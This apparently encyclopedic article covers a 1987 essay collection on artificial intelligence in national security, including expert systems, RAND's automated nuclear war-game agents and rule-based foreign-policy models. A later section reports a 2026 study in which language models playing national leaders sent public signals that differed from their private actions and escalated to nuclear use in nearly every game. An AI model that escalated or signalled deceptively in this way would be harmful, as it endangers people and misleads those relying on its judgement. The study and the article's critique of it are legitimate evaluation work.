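# Artificial Intelligence and National Security (1987), edited by Stephen J. Cimbala

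## The book, its editor and military AI in 1987

*Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (1987), edited by Stephen J. Cimbala, is a collection of essays on what artificial intelligence (AI) might do for governments in war and foreign policy. Lexington Books of Lexington, Massachusetts, published it. The contributors, mostly political scientists, wrote about intelligence analysis, nuclear war games, decisions to go to war, energy politics and missile defence. In practice, "artificial intelligence" then usually meant expert systems, which are programs that apply if-then rules from human specialists to a narrow field.

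Cimbala was a political scientist who wrote on nuclear strategy and on command and control, meaning the people, procedures and communications through which leaders direct military forces. He published on strategic command and communications in *Air University Review*, the professional journal of the United States Air Force, in 1984, and on American nuclear strategy in the same journal in 1987. Both subjects involve a shortage of time, because a missile attack would leave leaders minutes to interpret the warning, choose a reply and get the order out. A program that could shorten any of those steps was bound to interest people who worked on the problem.

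### How an expert system works, and how it fails

An expert system has two parts. One is a store of rules, the knowledge base. The other is a general-purpose program, the inference engine, which compares the rules with the facts at hand. An invented example shows the mechanism. Suppose a government wants early warning of an attack by a neighbour, and its analysts supply four rules:

1. If the neighbour has recalled reservists and cancelled leave, then it is mobilising.
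2. If it is mobilising and has announced no exercise, then the mobilisation is unexplained.
3. If the mobilisation is unexplained and army bridging units have moved to the border river, then an attack within ten days is likely.
4. If an attack within ten days is likely, then advise the duty officer to raise the alert.

An operator enters four facts: reservists recalled, leave cancelled, no exercise announced, bridging units at the river. On the first pass, only rule 1 has all its conditions met, so the engine adds "mobilising" to the facts. That satisfies rule 2, which adds "unexplained". Rule 3 then applies, followed by rule 4. It takes this chain of rules to get from reservists to an alert, and the program can print the chain as its explanation. Since the officer still decides whether to raise the alert, the program is a decision aid, software that informs or checks a human decision without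 making it.

Suppose an earthquake has brought down the bridges along the river. The neighbour recalls reservists to dig out survivors, cancels leave and sends its bridging units to the border. It announces no exercise because it is holding none. All four facts are true, all four rules apply, and the program advises an alert. Typing in the earthquake would change nothing, because no rule covers earthquakes. The program can just as easily miss a real attack. If the neighbour prepares one under cover of an announced exercise, rule 2 never applies and no warning appears. Both errors are examples of brittleness, the tendency of an expert system to fail badly, and without detecting the failure, outside the cases its rules cover.

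A fifth rule could block the alarm after an earthquake, but then the neighbour could attack in the week after one.

John Mallery (1994), who had read Cimbala's book, gives a careful account of these limits in *Thinking About Foreign Policy*, a review of the AI programs that political scientists had built up to 1986. He worked in both the political science department and the AI Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Although it is dated 1994, the text began as a master's thesis in February 1988. It won the department's prize and was presented to the International Studies Association that spring.

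Mallery argued that an expert system works only where its builders have all the relevant knowledge of the field, including a theory of how the field behaves. They also need to tell the program which rules matter when, because the possible combinations of rules and facts can grow exponentially and use up all the computing time. The field has to be narrow, and it also has to be stable, because each added rule can interact with the old ones in unforeseen ways. Mallery described constant change as the basic feature of international politics since 1945, which makes foreign policy close to the worst field for an expert system.

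The rules also took a lot of work to write. During the 1970s, small memories and slow processors limited programs to between 50 and 300 rules. By the late 1980s machines could hold hundreds of thousands, and the difficulty was getting the rules from specialists, who often could not state what they knew. Interviewers called knowledge engineers recorded them solving problems and traced the steps they took. Even a narrow field needed a couple of hundred rules, and a moderately complex system took about two years to build. Mallery called the task of collecting several thousand rules "truly monumental".

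Someone then had to check the result. Mallery reported that experts considered proofs of correctness infeasible for large programs, which left testing, where a tester runs cases through the program and compares its answers with known outcomes. Computer scientists have since proved much larger programs correct than they could in 1988, but such a proof shows that a program obeys its specification, and in the earthquake case the specification is wrong. Testing would miss the same error. The four invented rules take four yes-or-no inputs, so a tester could run all 16 possible cases and still miss the earthquake, because it is not among the inputs. With thirty inputs, there would be more than a billion cases to run.

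Enthusiasts often cited medicine, where programmers had built some of the first expert systems. Mallery replied that doctors checked a diagnosis before acting on it, and that nearly all the successes were in narrow commercial uses where mistakes did little harm. He concluded that nobody should entrust such systems with critical decisions, however well they seemed to work. He had a stake in the question because he was developing a rival kind of program that worked from ordinary written language, and he recommended that approach in the same text. His objections to rules hold even if his alternative was no better.

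### What the Pentagon wanted

In January 1983 Richard DeLauer, the US Department of Defense's under secretary for research and engineering, asked the Defense Science Board, a panel of scientific advisers, which military uses of AI deserved priority. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg chaired the task force that replied. Its report, *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984), which the department cleared for publication in January 1985, placed expert systems "at the core" of military applications and picked out seven areas: war simulation, battle management, electronic warfare, self-driving vehicles, missile defence, an electronic assistant for pilots, and logistics.

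They also endorsed Strategic Computing, a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the department's riskier research. DARPA had tied the programme to three specific problems to give researchers goals and a way to measure progress: a land vehicle that drives itself, the pilot's assistant, and planning for battles at sea and in the air.

The task force estimated that a laboratory demonstration might use 100 rules and take a day to answer, while life-or-death use in the field would need 10,000 rules and an answer in one second. The field system would therefore need a hundred times as many rules and have to answer more than 80,000 times as fast. Faster hardware could shorten the response time but do little to supply the rules, and the task force warned that acquiring them might cost more than the hardware and everything else together. Given Mallery's estimate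 of the labour in a few thousand rules, a 10,000-rule system seems a remote prospect for the 1980s, at least with the methods then in use.

Members of Lederberg's task force could not agree on when any of this would arrive. They left some of their differences unresolved and printed them in signed appendices, several of which contradict one another. Some members feared that optimistic dates would distort what the armed services bought over the following decade.

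Missile defence made military AI more consequential. In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to protect the United States against ballistic missiles. Any such system would need battle management, the computing that tracks targets, assigns weapons and coordinates the defence during an attack, and much of that work would have to happen faster than people can think.

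Mallery saw two pressures that would bring AI into foreign policy whether or not it was ready. The superpowers competed through technology, and government offices with adequate budgets tended to adopt new computing as it appeared. Government spending on AI reflected the superpower competition, with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies as the main buyers. According to Mallery, the Central Intelligence Agency and other intelligence agencies held a secret conference on AI every year. The State Department, by contrast, was still installing word processors. A book explaining the technology to students of strategy had an obvious audience.

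### The chapters

Mallery's reference list includes seven chapters with their page numbers. Philip Schrodt's *Patterns, Rules and Learning* (2004) cites an eighth, by Valerie Hudson, without page numbers. Schrodt, a political scientist who built forecasting programs, also contributed to the book.

| Pages | Author | Title (some shortened) |
|---|---|---|
| 21–34 | Stephen J. Andriole | Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Intelligence Analysis and Production |
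| 35–60 | Paul K. Davis | A New Analytic Technique for the Study of Deterrence, Escalation, Control, and War Termination |
| 61–86 | Stephen J. Majeski | A Recommendation Model of War Initiation |
| 89–107 | Philip A. Schrodt | Pattern Matching, Set Prediction, and Foreign Policy Analysis |
| 161–186 | W. R. Phillips | Alternative Futures in the Middle East |
| 189–201 | Donald A. Sylvan | Political Limits in the Energy Area |
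| 203–214 | Stephen J. Cimbala | Artificial Intelligence and SDI: Corollaries or Compatriots? |
| not given | Valerie M. Hudson | Using a Rule-Based Production System to Estimate Foreign Policy Behavior |

The contents of pages 1–20 and 108–160 remain unidentified. Hudson's chapter probably fills part of the second gap, which is long enough for two or three chapters of the usual length.

Little of the book is about weapons. Only Cimbala's twelve-page chapter, on missile defence, is about a weapons programme. Andriole's title refers to the work of intelligence analysts, and most of the other titles suggest models of how governments make decisions or of where a region or policy is heading. Davis's chapter belongs with these because it describes a nuclear war-gaming system that simulates the choices of national leaders. The system came from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that works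 largely for the US military.

The emphasis partly reflects who the contributors were. Schrodt recalled a small group of political scientists who met on the same conference panels throughout the 1980s, whom he nicknamed the "AI/IR Mafia" (IR stands for international relations). Hudson, Majeski and Donald Sylvan were members. They and Schrodt account for half of the eight known chapters. Davis was closer to the Pentagon. Lederberg's task force thanked a "P. Davis" of RAND, presumably the same man, for briefing it.

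Allan Din (1987) gathered specialists from six countries for another collection that year, *Arms and artificial intelligence*, produced for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and published by Oxford University Press. SIPRI presented it as the first broad overview of machine intelligence in international security. Its chapters deal with computer hardware, Strategic Computing, the automated battlefield and the software problems of strategic defence. They also cover arms control, a subject absent from the known titles in Cimbala's book, with chapters on computers in treaty verification and on an expert system that Din had designed for nuclear arms control. Davis wrote for both volumes. Din's collection was the better source on what the machines could do and how they might affect disarmament, while Cimbala's was more useful for seeing how political scientists turned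 theories of foreign policy into programs.

A year later, Lexington Books published another book on the subject, the 385-page *Defense applications of artificial intelligence* (Andriole and Hopple, 1988). One of its editors had contributed to Cimbala's volume.

No journal review of Cimbala's collection has been found. The closest thing to a review is in the footnotes of Mallery, a colleague in the same small field. He called Davis's chapter a "short, cogent overview" of the RAND system. He found Andriole suitably sober about expert systems in intelligence work but complained that he had left out several applications expected soon. The research continued for a few years, and in 1991 Hudson edited a successor, *Artificial Intelligence and International Politics*, with new chapters by Schrodt, Majeski and Donald Sylvan.

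By Schrodt's account, the group effort then collapsed in the early 1990s for three reasons. First, interest in AI fell everywhere after the inflated promises of the previous decade, and firms that made specialised AI computers went bankrupt. He noted the irony that many of the techniques of the 1980s did work, and dropped out of sight partly because ordinary computers had become powerful enough to run them. Second, several members of the circle turned to postmodern theory and, he wrote, took shared research grants with them. Schrodt was a party to this quarrel and still angry about it, so this reason needs some discounting. Third, statistical researchers in the discipline became absorbed in whether democracies fight one another, a question that existing methods could handle.

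## Computer players in nuclear war games

Paul Davis wanted people who argued about nuclear escalation to write their arguments as programs. His chapter in Cimbala's book also exists as a 33-page RAND paper, *A new analytic technique for the study of deterrence, escalation control* (May 1986). Davis, Bankes and Kahan (1986), in *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games*, cite it for the claim that the study of deterrence and escalation had made no major analytic advance since the early 1960s. They argued that programs that modelled national leaders could supply the missing rigour. Their longer report, on which Cimbala commented, explains how the system works.

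In a traditional political-military war game, a Red team plays the Soviet leadership, a Blue team plays the American leadership, and a control team rules on what happens. Such games were hard to repeat because each team behaved differently, and few specialists were available to play a convincing Soviet leader. The RAND Strategy Assessment Center, with support from the Defense Department's Director of Net Assessment, set out to replace the human players with programs. In *The Rand Strategy Assessment Center*, Davis and Winnefeld (1983) presented automated play as a way to study many scenarios.

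Four main programs ran the game in what became the RAND Strategy Assessment System. The Red and Blue Agents made decisions for the two superpowers and their alliances, and the Green Agent decided for other countries. The Force Agent worked out the results of combat and kept track of time. People could take over any of these roles, and in most of RAND's research at least one person did.

### Ivans and Sams

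Nobody knew how a Soviet or American leadership would behave in a nuclear war, so RAND built several versions of each, nicknamed Ivans and Sams. An analyst began with a short essay on a leadership's outlook and temperament, then filled in a checklist covering matters such as its appetite for risk and its policy on nuclear weapons. The analyst then drew up decision trees and marked the likely moves up and down on a grid of 17 levels of conflict before writing any rules.

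Ivan K, one of the Soviet examples, is somewhat aggressive and contemptuous of the United States but strongly averse to nuclear war. He would invade Iran if he saw an opening, but would not intend to start a war in Europe. Sam 5 represents flexible response, the ability to answer an attack with a limited, chosen retaliation rather than an all-out one. He would fire a few nuclear weapons to show resolve and would consider a general nuclear battle in Europe a failure of his strategy. One reviewer called Ivan K "mealy-mouthed" and unlike any Soviet leader the West would meet in a crisis, while others found him very realistic. Davis and colleagues saw this disagreement as a reason to have more than one Ivan.

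RAND's rules also differed from those in the expert systems of the time. Builders of a medical expert system could take its rules from doctors who had seen thousands of patients, but RAND's rules were hypotheses because no one had seen a war between superpowers.

Glaser and Davis (1983), in *Treatment of Escalation in the Rand Strategy Assessment Center*, also considered formal decision analysis, which calculates the best choice from the probabilities and values of the possible outcomes. They expected it to help analysts develop and check rules, but they expected little of it to appear in the finished programs.

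### One escalation decision, rule by rule

The leadership program is inactive for most of the game, while programs for the military commands carry out its current plan. Each plan contains conditions that reactivate the leadership, for example if the enemy escalates. The program then follows a fixed sequence:

1. It rates the war in the main theatre and elsewhere, and checks for warning of an enemy escalation.
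2. It updates its assumptions about the opponent, third countries and combat.
3. It can project where the present plan leads.
4. It selects a level of escalation, then objectives, then a strategy, which together pick out one plan from a stock that analysts wrote in advance.
5. It sets limits on the plan, such as which commanders may use nuclear weapons.
6. It tests the plan by running the war forward in simulation, and tries another if the plan fails.

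Analysts had to write the plans because, according to Davis and colleagues, AI at the time was far from able to invent a sensible strategy from scratch.

Their report prints part of the table that one Ivan uses after a demonstrative nuclear strike in Europe, in which a few weapons are fired mainly as a signal. If the program has rated the main theatre as "progress", events elsewhere as "good", prospects as "good" and risks as "low", the matching row lists two options in order. The first is to keep nuclear use at the demonstrative level, and the second is general use of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. If the main theatre is rated "goals-met" instead, an earlier row applies, and the program looks for a way to end the war whatever the prospects or risks.

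The program now tests a plan of the first kind. In the simulated future, a simplified model of the American leadership makes Blue's decisions. This model reflects Ivan's assumptions about its opponent, which may be wrong. If NATO halts the Soviet advance in this simulation, the plan fails, and the program tries other strategies at the same level of escalation, then other objectives. If all of them fail, it tests plans for general nuclear use. If none of those pass, it notifies a human operator.

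Ivan K's decisions depend on terms such as "progress", which are defined by separate rules. Davis and colleagues give the rules for the next level up, a general tactical nuclear war, where the program combines the ground that Soviet forces have gained with the ratio of Soviet to NATO nuclear forces in Europe. An advance counts as "progress" only if the ratio is at least 1.5. Between 1.0 and 1.5, it counts as "no progress". Below 0.65, even an army that has reached all its objectives counts as suffering "serious losses". Davis and colleagues admitted that the ratio was a convenience for the prototype, and that realistic rules would be based on what the remaining weapons could accomplish. But a critic could see the 1.5 threshold, change it to 1.2, for example, and run the simulated war again.

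Ivan's model of its American opponent can change during the war. Suppose Ivan began by assuming that the Americans would back down, and a conventional war has now broken out in Europe. If Ivan detects warning of NATO nuclear use there, an illustrative table switches the model to a more resolute opponent, who would carry out NATO's declared policy up to an all-out attack. Signs of something worse switch it to the most dangerous opponent in the set. These opponent models do not run simulations of their own, because Ivan would then have to simulate an American simulating Ivan, and so on without end.

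The decision tables are part of the program itself. RAND had designed a language, Rand-Abel, that let the computer run a table written much as an analyst would draw it on paper. The program also automatically logged the reasons for its decisions. Each prototype leadership was about 4,000 lines of code, and analysts with modest programming skills could read and change the important rules.

### What RAND claimed for it

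RAND intended the programs to generate plausible wars in which analysts could compare forces and strategies, and to advise or replace human teams in games. Davis and colleagues also saw value in writing the rules, because two specialists who disagreed about whether Moscow would use nuclear weapons might find that they were picturing different situations.

They did not claim to predict, and wrote that validating predictions of this kind was impossible even in principle. They proposed easier tests. A program should usually do as well as an experienced control team, take account of the factors that people with high-level experience consider, use reasoning that reviewers find realistic, and help analysts locate their disagreements. By April 1986 they believed that the prototypes had passed all of these tests except the comparison with control teams. They called this judgement "inherently and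 unabashedly subjective". They had not yet used the leadership programs in an applied study. In *Concepts and Models of Escalation*, Davis and Stan (1984) had likewise offered their escalation rules as a source of insight and plausible inputs for war games, rather than of answers.

Mallery reports that the system reached users in about four years and that its developers warned against operational use. He worried that it had reached users before anyone had tested its validity. RAND's own tests give some support to that worry, because they compare the programs with the opinions of war gamers, who had no more experience of a superpower war than the programmers did.

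RAND's best reply was that planners who refuse to model an opponent still make assumptions about him, and those may be wrong too. A program at least puts the assumptions in writing, and an analyst can run it many times with different ones and read the reasons for each result. This is a good argument for using the system to examine assumptions, but it gives no reason to believe a particular result, because running a mistaken rule many times does not correct it.

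Davis and colleagues acknowledged that even when individual rules are readable, the combined effect of a large collection of them can be as hard to understand as ordinary computer code. The prototypes were also brittle. Most of the work assumed a war that began with a Soviet invasion of Southwest Asia, and the rules left out the personal and political pressures that weigh on leaders in ordinary crises. Davis and colleagues suggested that a program could include a description of the cases it covered and warn users when they went outside them, but this would help only with gaps its developers knew about.

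RAND still simulates nuclear crises. In *The RAND Ontological Model for Assessing Nuclear Crisis Escalation Risk (ROMANCER)*, Geist, Goldfeld and colleagues (2025) describe a prototype for flagging strategies that are more likely to cause escalation than they seem, for example because leaders misperceive each other. They do not intend it to find good strategies.

### Language models as national leaders

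Large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to produce their own, can play a national leader without anyone writing rules. Unlike a table of rules, they can also respond to events that no programmer foresaw. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues found that several of these models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran longer games, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

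On every turn, both players assessed the situation and forecast the other's move. Each then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions came from a list of 30, running from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne adapted the list from the "escalation ladder" of Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist of the 1950s and 1960s. RAND's designers had also drawn on Kahn's ideas. Payne gave the models the options in words, without the numbers used to score them.

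At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was a game in which GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. In 76% of games, play reached threats of strategic nuclear attack, meaning attack on the enemy's homeland. Counting self-play as two appearances, each model appeared 14 times, and Payne reports how often each crossed three thresholds:

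| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. Payne told Axios that the models were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

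GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the circumstances. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of its games against other models. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so time pressure may not account for the whole difference.

### Why the results are not forecasts

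Some of the nuclear war in the table was accidental. To imitate the confusion of a real crisis, Payne's software occasionally replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one and told only that player. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened this way, after it had chosen a lesser step. *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Payne's totals nevertheless include these accidents as the model's behaviour. Payne does explain the two cases in his text, but the objection is sound, and it also applies to his assessment of one of Gemini's forecasts. Gemini predicted a nuclear threat just before all-out war, which Payne cites as a dramatic failure of foresight. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning, so the forecast was close to its actual choice.

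The game's design may also have encouraged the players to escalate. *AI Goes Nuclear* (2026) reports that a senior RAND researcher asked whether the design rewarded escalation, and Payne's transcripts give grounds for the suspicion. In one scenario, the players read that "this opportunity may not come again", and Claude quoted the line as its reason for making a strategic nuclear threat. The briefing also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so a model that played that leader aggressively may simply have been following instructions.

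The sample was also small. Each model made 14 appearances, so one different outcome would change its rate by seven percentage points. No people played the same games, so the results cannot show whether human players would have been more restrained under the same instructions. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and considers such simulations useful only after they are calibrated against human reasoning. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* praises the design and finds the paper more carefully qualified than most headlines about it. The university's press release, King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies the 95% figure to threats, although the paper gives the same percentage for actual tactical use.

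Payne's tournament is therefore no better founded than Ivan K as a forecast of what governments would do. It is better evidence about the language models themselves, because he observed their behaviour. That behaviour is harder to explain than an Ivan's, because when an Ivan holds back, an analyst can find the row in the table responsible. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that rewards answers human raters prefer, but he says no one outside OpenAI can prove it.

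The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning during the games. That reasoning is also model output and may not have caused the moves, whereas RAND's log drew on the rules that had produced the decision. In one game Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and made a strategic nuclear threat on the same turn. RAND's analysts could delete a faulty rule and rerun the game, but no one can do that with these models. A tester can only set up situations and watch, and one who had never set a deadline would have recorded GPT-5.2 as the cautious player.

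## Programs that model foreign policy and assist intelligence analysts

Majeski modelled recommendations that American officials had made, and Schrodt worked from files of past events, so a critic could compare their programs with the historical record. RAND's programmers could not check their rules this way because there had been no war between the superpowers. Andriole wrote about the government analysts who follow such events and try to predict what will happen next.

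### Help for the analyst

According to Mallery, Andriole's chapter, subtitled "Some Opportunities and the Limits to Growth", reviewed uses of AI in strategic intelligence, the study of what other states can do and intend to do. Besides cautioning about expert systems, Andriole suggested unsolved problems in political and decision analysis for AI researchers to work on. Mallery does not name the problems.

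One example of the help then available is a program that Douglas Lenat and two colleagues reported on in 1983, which Mallery describes elsewhere in his review. It was meant for "indications and warning", which involves following reports of military movements to predict an attack. The prototype had 60 rules and could take in 30 reports a minute. It used strict rules to build a cautious picture of the situation while using loose rules to build a speculative one, and the designers supposed that the truth lay between them. The program also stored how long each military process usually took and used this to work out the earliest and latest dates by which an army could be ready.

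An analyst could compare the two pictures to see how much of a warning depended on loose inference. This comparison would not help with the earthquake that caused the four-rule warning program described earlier to fail, because both pictures would omit the earthquake.

By 1986, Lenat and a co-author expected military and intelligence systems with 10,000 to 100,000 rules. They hoped the systems would preserve expertise when analysts changed jobs. They also hoped the systems would curb wishful thinking, in which people notice only the reports that support what they already believe, although rules taken from the analysts could contain the same beliefs.

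Mallery found four applications missing from the chapter: recognizing weapons and military installations in satellite images, uses in cryptography, very fast keyword search, and software that indexes documents and drafts reports from them. According to Mallery, the Connection Machine, a computer with 64,000 processors, could search 200 megabytes of text in a fifth of a second, but loading the text took two minutes.

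The intelligence agencies were already interested in images. The minutes of their AI Steering Group (CIA, 1984) mention a planned seminar on image understanding and describe a Navy program for identifying ships by radar, which had classified 84% of its targets correctly in a recent test. The program still relied on people to inspect much of the image. In a sample session from December 1983, it prompted the operator to rate how strongly they believed the ship had a gap between its aft mast and its aft superstructure. The operator entered 5, and the program reported a strong suspicion that the ship was a Coontz-class American destroyer. Andriole was writing for the public and could not have drawn on everything the agencies knew, since some of it, including the CIA's own 60-page survey of possible uses for AI, was secret.

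### Rules for recommending a war

Majeski's chapter described ROSTOW, a program he had built with David Sylvan (not the Donald Sylvan who wrote the book's energy chapter). The program was meant to reproduce the recommendations of Walt Rostow, deputy to President Kennedy's national security adviser, at about a dozen stages of Kennedy's decision in late 1961 to send more military advisers to Vietnam.

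According to Mallery, the modellers described the decision and the bureaucracy around it as a set of statements. Some of these reflected Kennedy's views, which limited what an adviser could usefully propose. The model then applied two kinds of rules to the statements, one expressing general norms of bureaucratic behaviour and the other Rostow's own ways of interpreting a situation.

Two invented rules show how the kinds combine, and why they are hard to carry to another case:

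1. If the president has ruled out an option, do not recommend it.
2. If guerrillas supplied from abroad are gaining ground, recommend force against the supplier.

If the guerrillas are gaining and the president has ruled out ground troops, rule 2 calls for force, rule 1 excludes ground troops, and the program recommends bombing. Rule 1 would also apply to Korea in 1950, but rule 2 would not, because North Korea invaded with a regular army. A modeller would have to add a third rule to make the program recommend intervention there. Each rule added this way makes the program more a description of its cases than a theory of war.

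P. J. Giers, who studied ROSTOW at MIT in 1986, found much the same thing in the real program. Its authors had tried to keep theory separate from data, but the program's bureaucratic norms had become tied to particular scenarios. Mallery added that the program could not represent officials who held different beliefs.

Majeski next looked for rules in a culture that officials shared. His chapter is subtitled "The Plausibility and Generalizability of General Cultural Rules", and Mallery describes its aim as a formal theory of how "bureaucratic culture" makes a recommendation of war conceivable or not. Mallery reports no test of these rules. In a 1985 conference paper, Majeski had compared Vietnam in 1961 with Korea in 1950. If the chapter relied on the same two cases, they were weak support for a general theory, because the United States deepened its involvement both times and a program that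 always recommended intervention would have got both outcomes right.

Donald Sylvan's energy model simulated three representative members of Congress voting on an imaginary bill to fund energy research. Mallery describes it from two of Sylvan's 1987 papers, one of which is probably the chapter in this book. The simulated members cared about re-election, their constituents and their public image, and much less about the eventual cost of energy or national security. The model predicted lower spending than economic models in which legislators choose the best policy, and Sylvan concluded from his empirical research that his model gave the better account. However, low spending is close to what he had assumed, so the evidence for the model has to come from the comparison with real votes.

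Phillips's chapter gave the results of three simulations of the Middle East's future. Mallery lists the chapter without describing it, but he does describe a study of developing countries that Phillips and M. M. Ensign published in 1982. They created several imaginary governments by combining economic strategies, such as self-reliance, with political ones, such as a return to traditional values. They then confronted each government with troubles such as a poor harvest. Modernising governments had the most political instability, and traditionalist ones had little. Phillips and Ensign ran the study on software designed to simulate physical mechanisms.

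### Matching a crisis to past ones

Schrodt worked around the shortage of cases by not modelling the reasoning. His programs searched files of past events for sequences that resembled the present one and forecast whatever had followed them. He argued that human experts also forecast from precedents. Mallery summarises several of Schrodt's papers from 1984 to 1987 together, so his account describes their general approach and cannot be attributed specifically to the chapter in Cimbala's book.

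The files contain event data. A coder reads news reports and records each event's date, the country that acted, the country it acted upon and the type of action, such as a threat. One way to compare two sequences of events is the Levenshtein distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. In an invented example, a current crisis has so far run *accusation, threat, troop movement*. A past crisis that ran *accusation, threat, talks, troop movement* is at distance 1, because deleting the talks makes the two identical. One that ran *talks, accusation, threat* is at distance 2, because matching it to the current crisis requires deleting the talks and adding a troop movement.

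Schrodt's forecasts took the form of set prediction, a short list of events, one of which the forecaster expects to occur. Suppose the file holds 100 past crises and the program picks out the ten closest. Talks came next in four of the ten, a new threat in three, a border clash in two and sanctions in one. In the whole file, talks came next in 35 crises, a threat in 25, sanctions in 15 and a clash in only 5, while in 20 nothing important followed. The program can now make its list as long as it likes:

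| Events on the list | Correct in the ten closest crises | Correct in all 100 crises | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks | 40% | 35% | 5 points |
| Talks, threat | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Talks, threat, clash | 90% | 65% | 25 points |
| Talks, threat, clash, sanctions | 100% | 80% | 20 points |
| All four, or nothing important | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The last list is useless because it cannot be wrong. The first shows little more than that crises often lead to talks. Matching improves the list of three most, because clashes are rare in general but followed two of the ten closest crises. A government that has to prepare for everything on the list might still want a shorter one. Ten matches are also very few, and a different outcome in one could change a figure in the second column by ten points.

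Schrodt tested another method, the Holland classifier, on real data. It starts with a set of simple rules, keeps those that forecast well and recombines them, imitating natural selection. From 40 days of events between two countries, his program forecast the set of events over the next 20 days. It used 32 rules and ran slowly on an Apple II home computer. It performed about 95% as well as a mathematically optimised estimator, so if the estimator had been right half the time, the program would have been right slightly less than half the time. The test covered only the United States' dealings with Britain, France and West Germany, because the method needed a great many events to learn from. Relations between close allies produce many events but few of the crises that governments most want to foresee.

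Mallery thought this approach suited shallow work on large files. He objected that a program that compares strings of codes can match their order but cannot represent how the events are related. For example, two crises may each contain a threat followed by a troop movement, but in one the troops were carrying out the threat, while in the other they were reacting to something else.

### How to tell whether a model is right

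Mallery listed many ways political models can mislead. He thought the field was too young to judge existing programs against this list, but several of his points apply directly to the chapters in Cimbala's book.

Hand-coded data can be unreliable because two coders may read the same diplomatic note differently. Mallery wanted modellers to check that coders agreed with each other, with an accepted standard and with their own earlier work. Even coders who agree perfectly may read the note differently from the foreign minister who received it, and a program meant to reproduce the minister's reasoning must use the minister's reading.

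Most of the programs also had very few cases. The largest test in Mallery's review used 383 conflicts to evaluate CHINA WATCHER, which Akihiko Tanaka built to forecast China's responses to conflicts from precedents. The program was right 60% of the time about physical involvement and 82% of the time about verbal statements. Mallery does not say how well a simple guess would have done, such as always predicting the same response. A model of American policy towards the Dominican Republic had only 38 events to work with. Its developers acknowledged that it missed some decisions because it could not represent delay. Mallery saw such failures as useful because they show a modeller what a theory lacks.

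Success can be harder to interpret because different rules may produce the same outcome, which Mallery calls the equifinality problem. If an adviser recommends force against communists on twelve occasions, each time to a president who wants to hear it, the rule "recommend force against communists" reproduces all twelve recommendations, and so does "recommend what the president wants to hear". The rules would give different advice only if the president wanted to withdraw, and a single historical episode may not include such an occasion. Mallery's remedy was to apply a model to many cases and look for a pattern in its errors, much as astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in another planet's orbit. This remedy was not available for ROSTOW because the program was tied to one decision.

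The modellers defended rule-based programs against the statisticians who dominated their discipline. They argued that a statistical model needs many comparable cases, but governments make their gravest decisions only once, in a world that keeps changing. Each extra factor in the model uses up some of the scarce data. Statistical models also tend to project existing trends, so they do badly at predicting rare breaks, which often matter most. Rules can express an official's goals, the precedents he has in mind and the inferences he draws from them. As with RAND's tables, an investigator can change a rule and run the program again.

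Mallery supported the emphasis on precedent with a result from computer science. In 1985 David Chapman proved that, for a general class of problems, the time needed to find a sequence of actions that achieves several goals can grow exponentially with the length of the plan, because one action may undo another. Mallery inferred that governments cannot plan everything from first principles and must reuse plans that worked before. Chapman's proof makes it likely that officials take shortcuts, but it does not show that precedent is the shortcut they take or that a modeller has found the right precedents.

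The modellers had the strongest case for using programs when they examined theories. Dwain Mefford rewrote Morton Kaplan's well-known account of the balance of power as a set of rules, and found logical gaps that readers had been filling in. The argument that one case is too few for a statistical model does not justify models like ROSTOW, because one case is also too few to decide between two sets of rules that fit it.

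### From hand-written rules to forecasts

In his 2004 epilogue, Schrodt called sequence analysis "a complete dead-end", with one exception. Nobody had followed up on the matching techniques, even though biologists were using similar ones to compare genes. Several members of the 1980s group had left universities, and none had trained students to continue the work.

The exception was the hidden Markov model, a method used in speech recognition. It treats a crisis as a series of unseen stages, each with its own likely events, so the same accusation can mean different things in a quiet period and after an attack. Schrodt had once thought it might be the answer, but it disappointed him. The problem of equifinality recurred, since different sets of parameter values fitted the same events, and he found the values hard to interpret.

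He considered the machine coding of events the real success. Human coders managed six to ten events an hour, while his group's program TABARI coded about 10,000 a second. It could recode the group's 200,000 events from the Arab-Israeli conflict in about half a minute, a job that would have taken a person at least 20,000 hours, or some ten years of full-time work. The program also gave the same words the same code every time, whereas military experts in the 1980s had tended to overrate China's forces because they knew China to be a large communist country. A program can also be biased, but its bias is in a word list that a researcher can inspect and correct. As late as 1998, specialists in early warning had dismissed automated coding as beyond foreseeable knowledge. In 2004 the last large project to use human coders closed, after its sponsor had compared it directly with TABARI.

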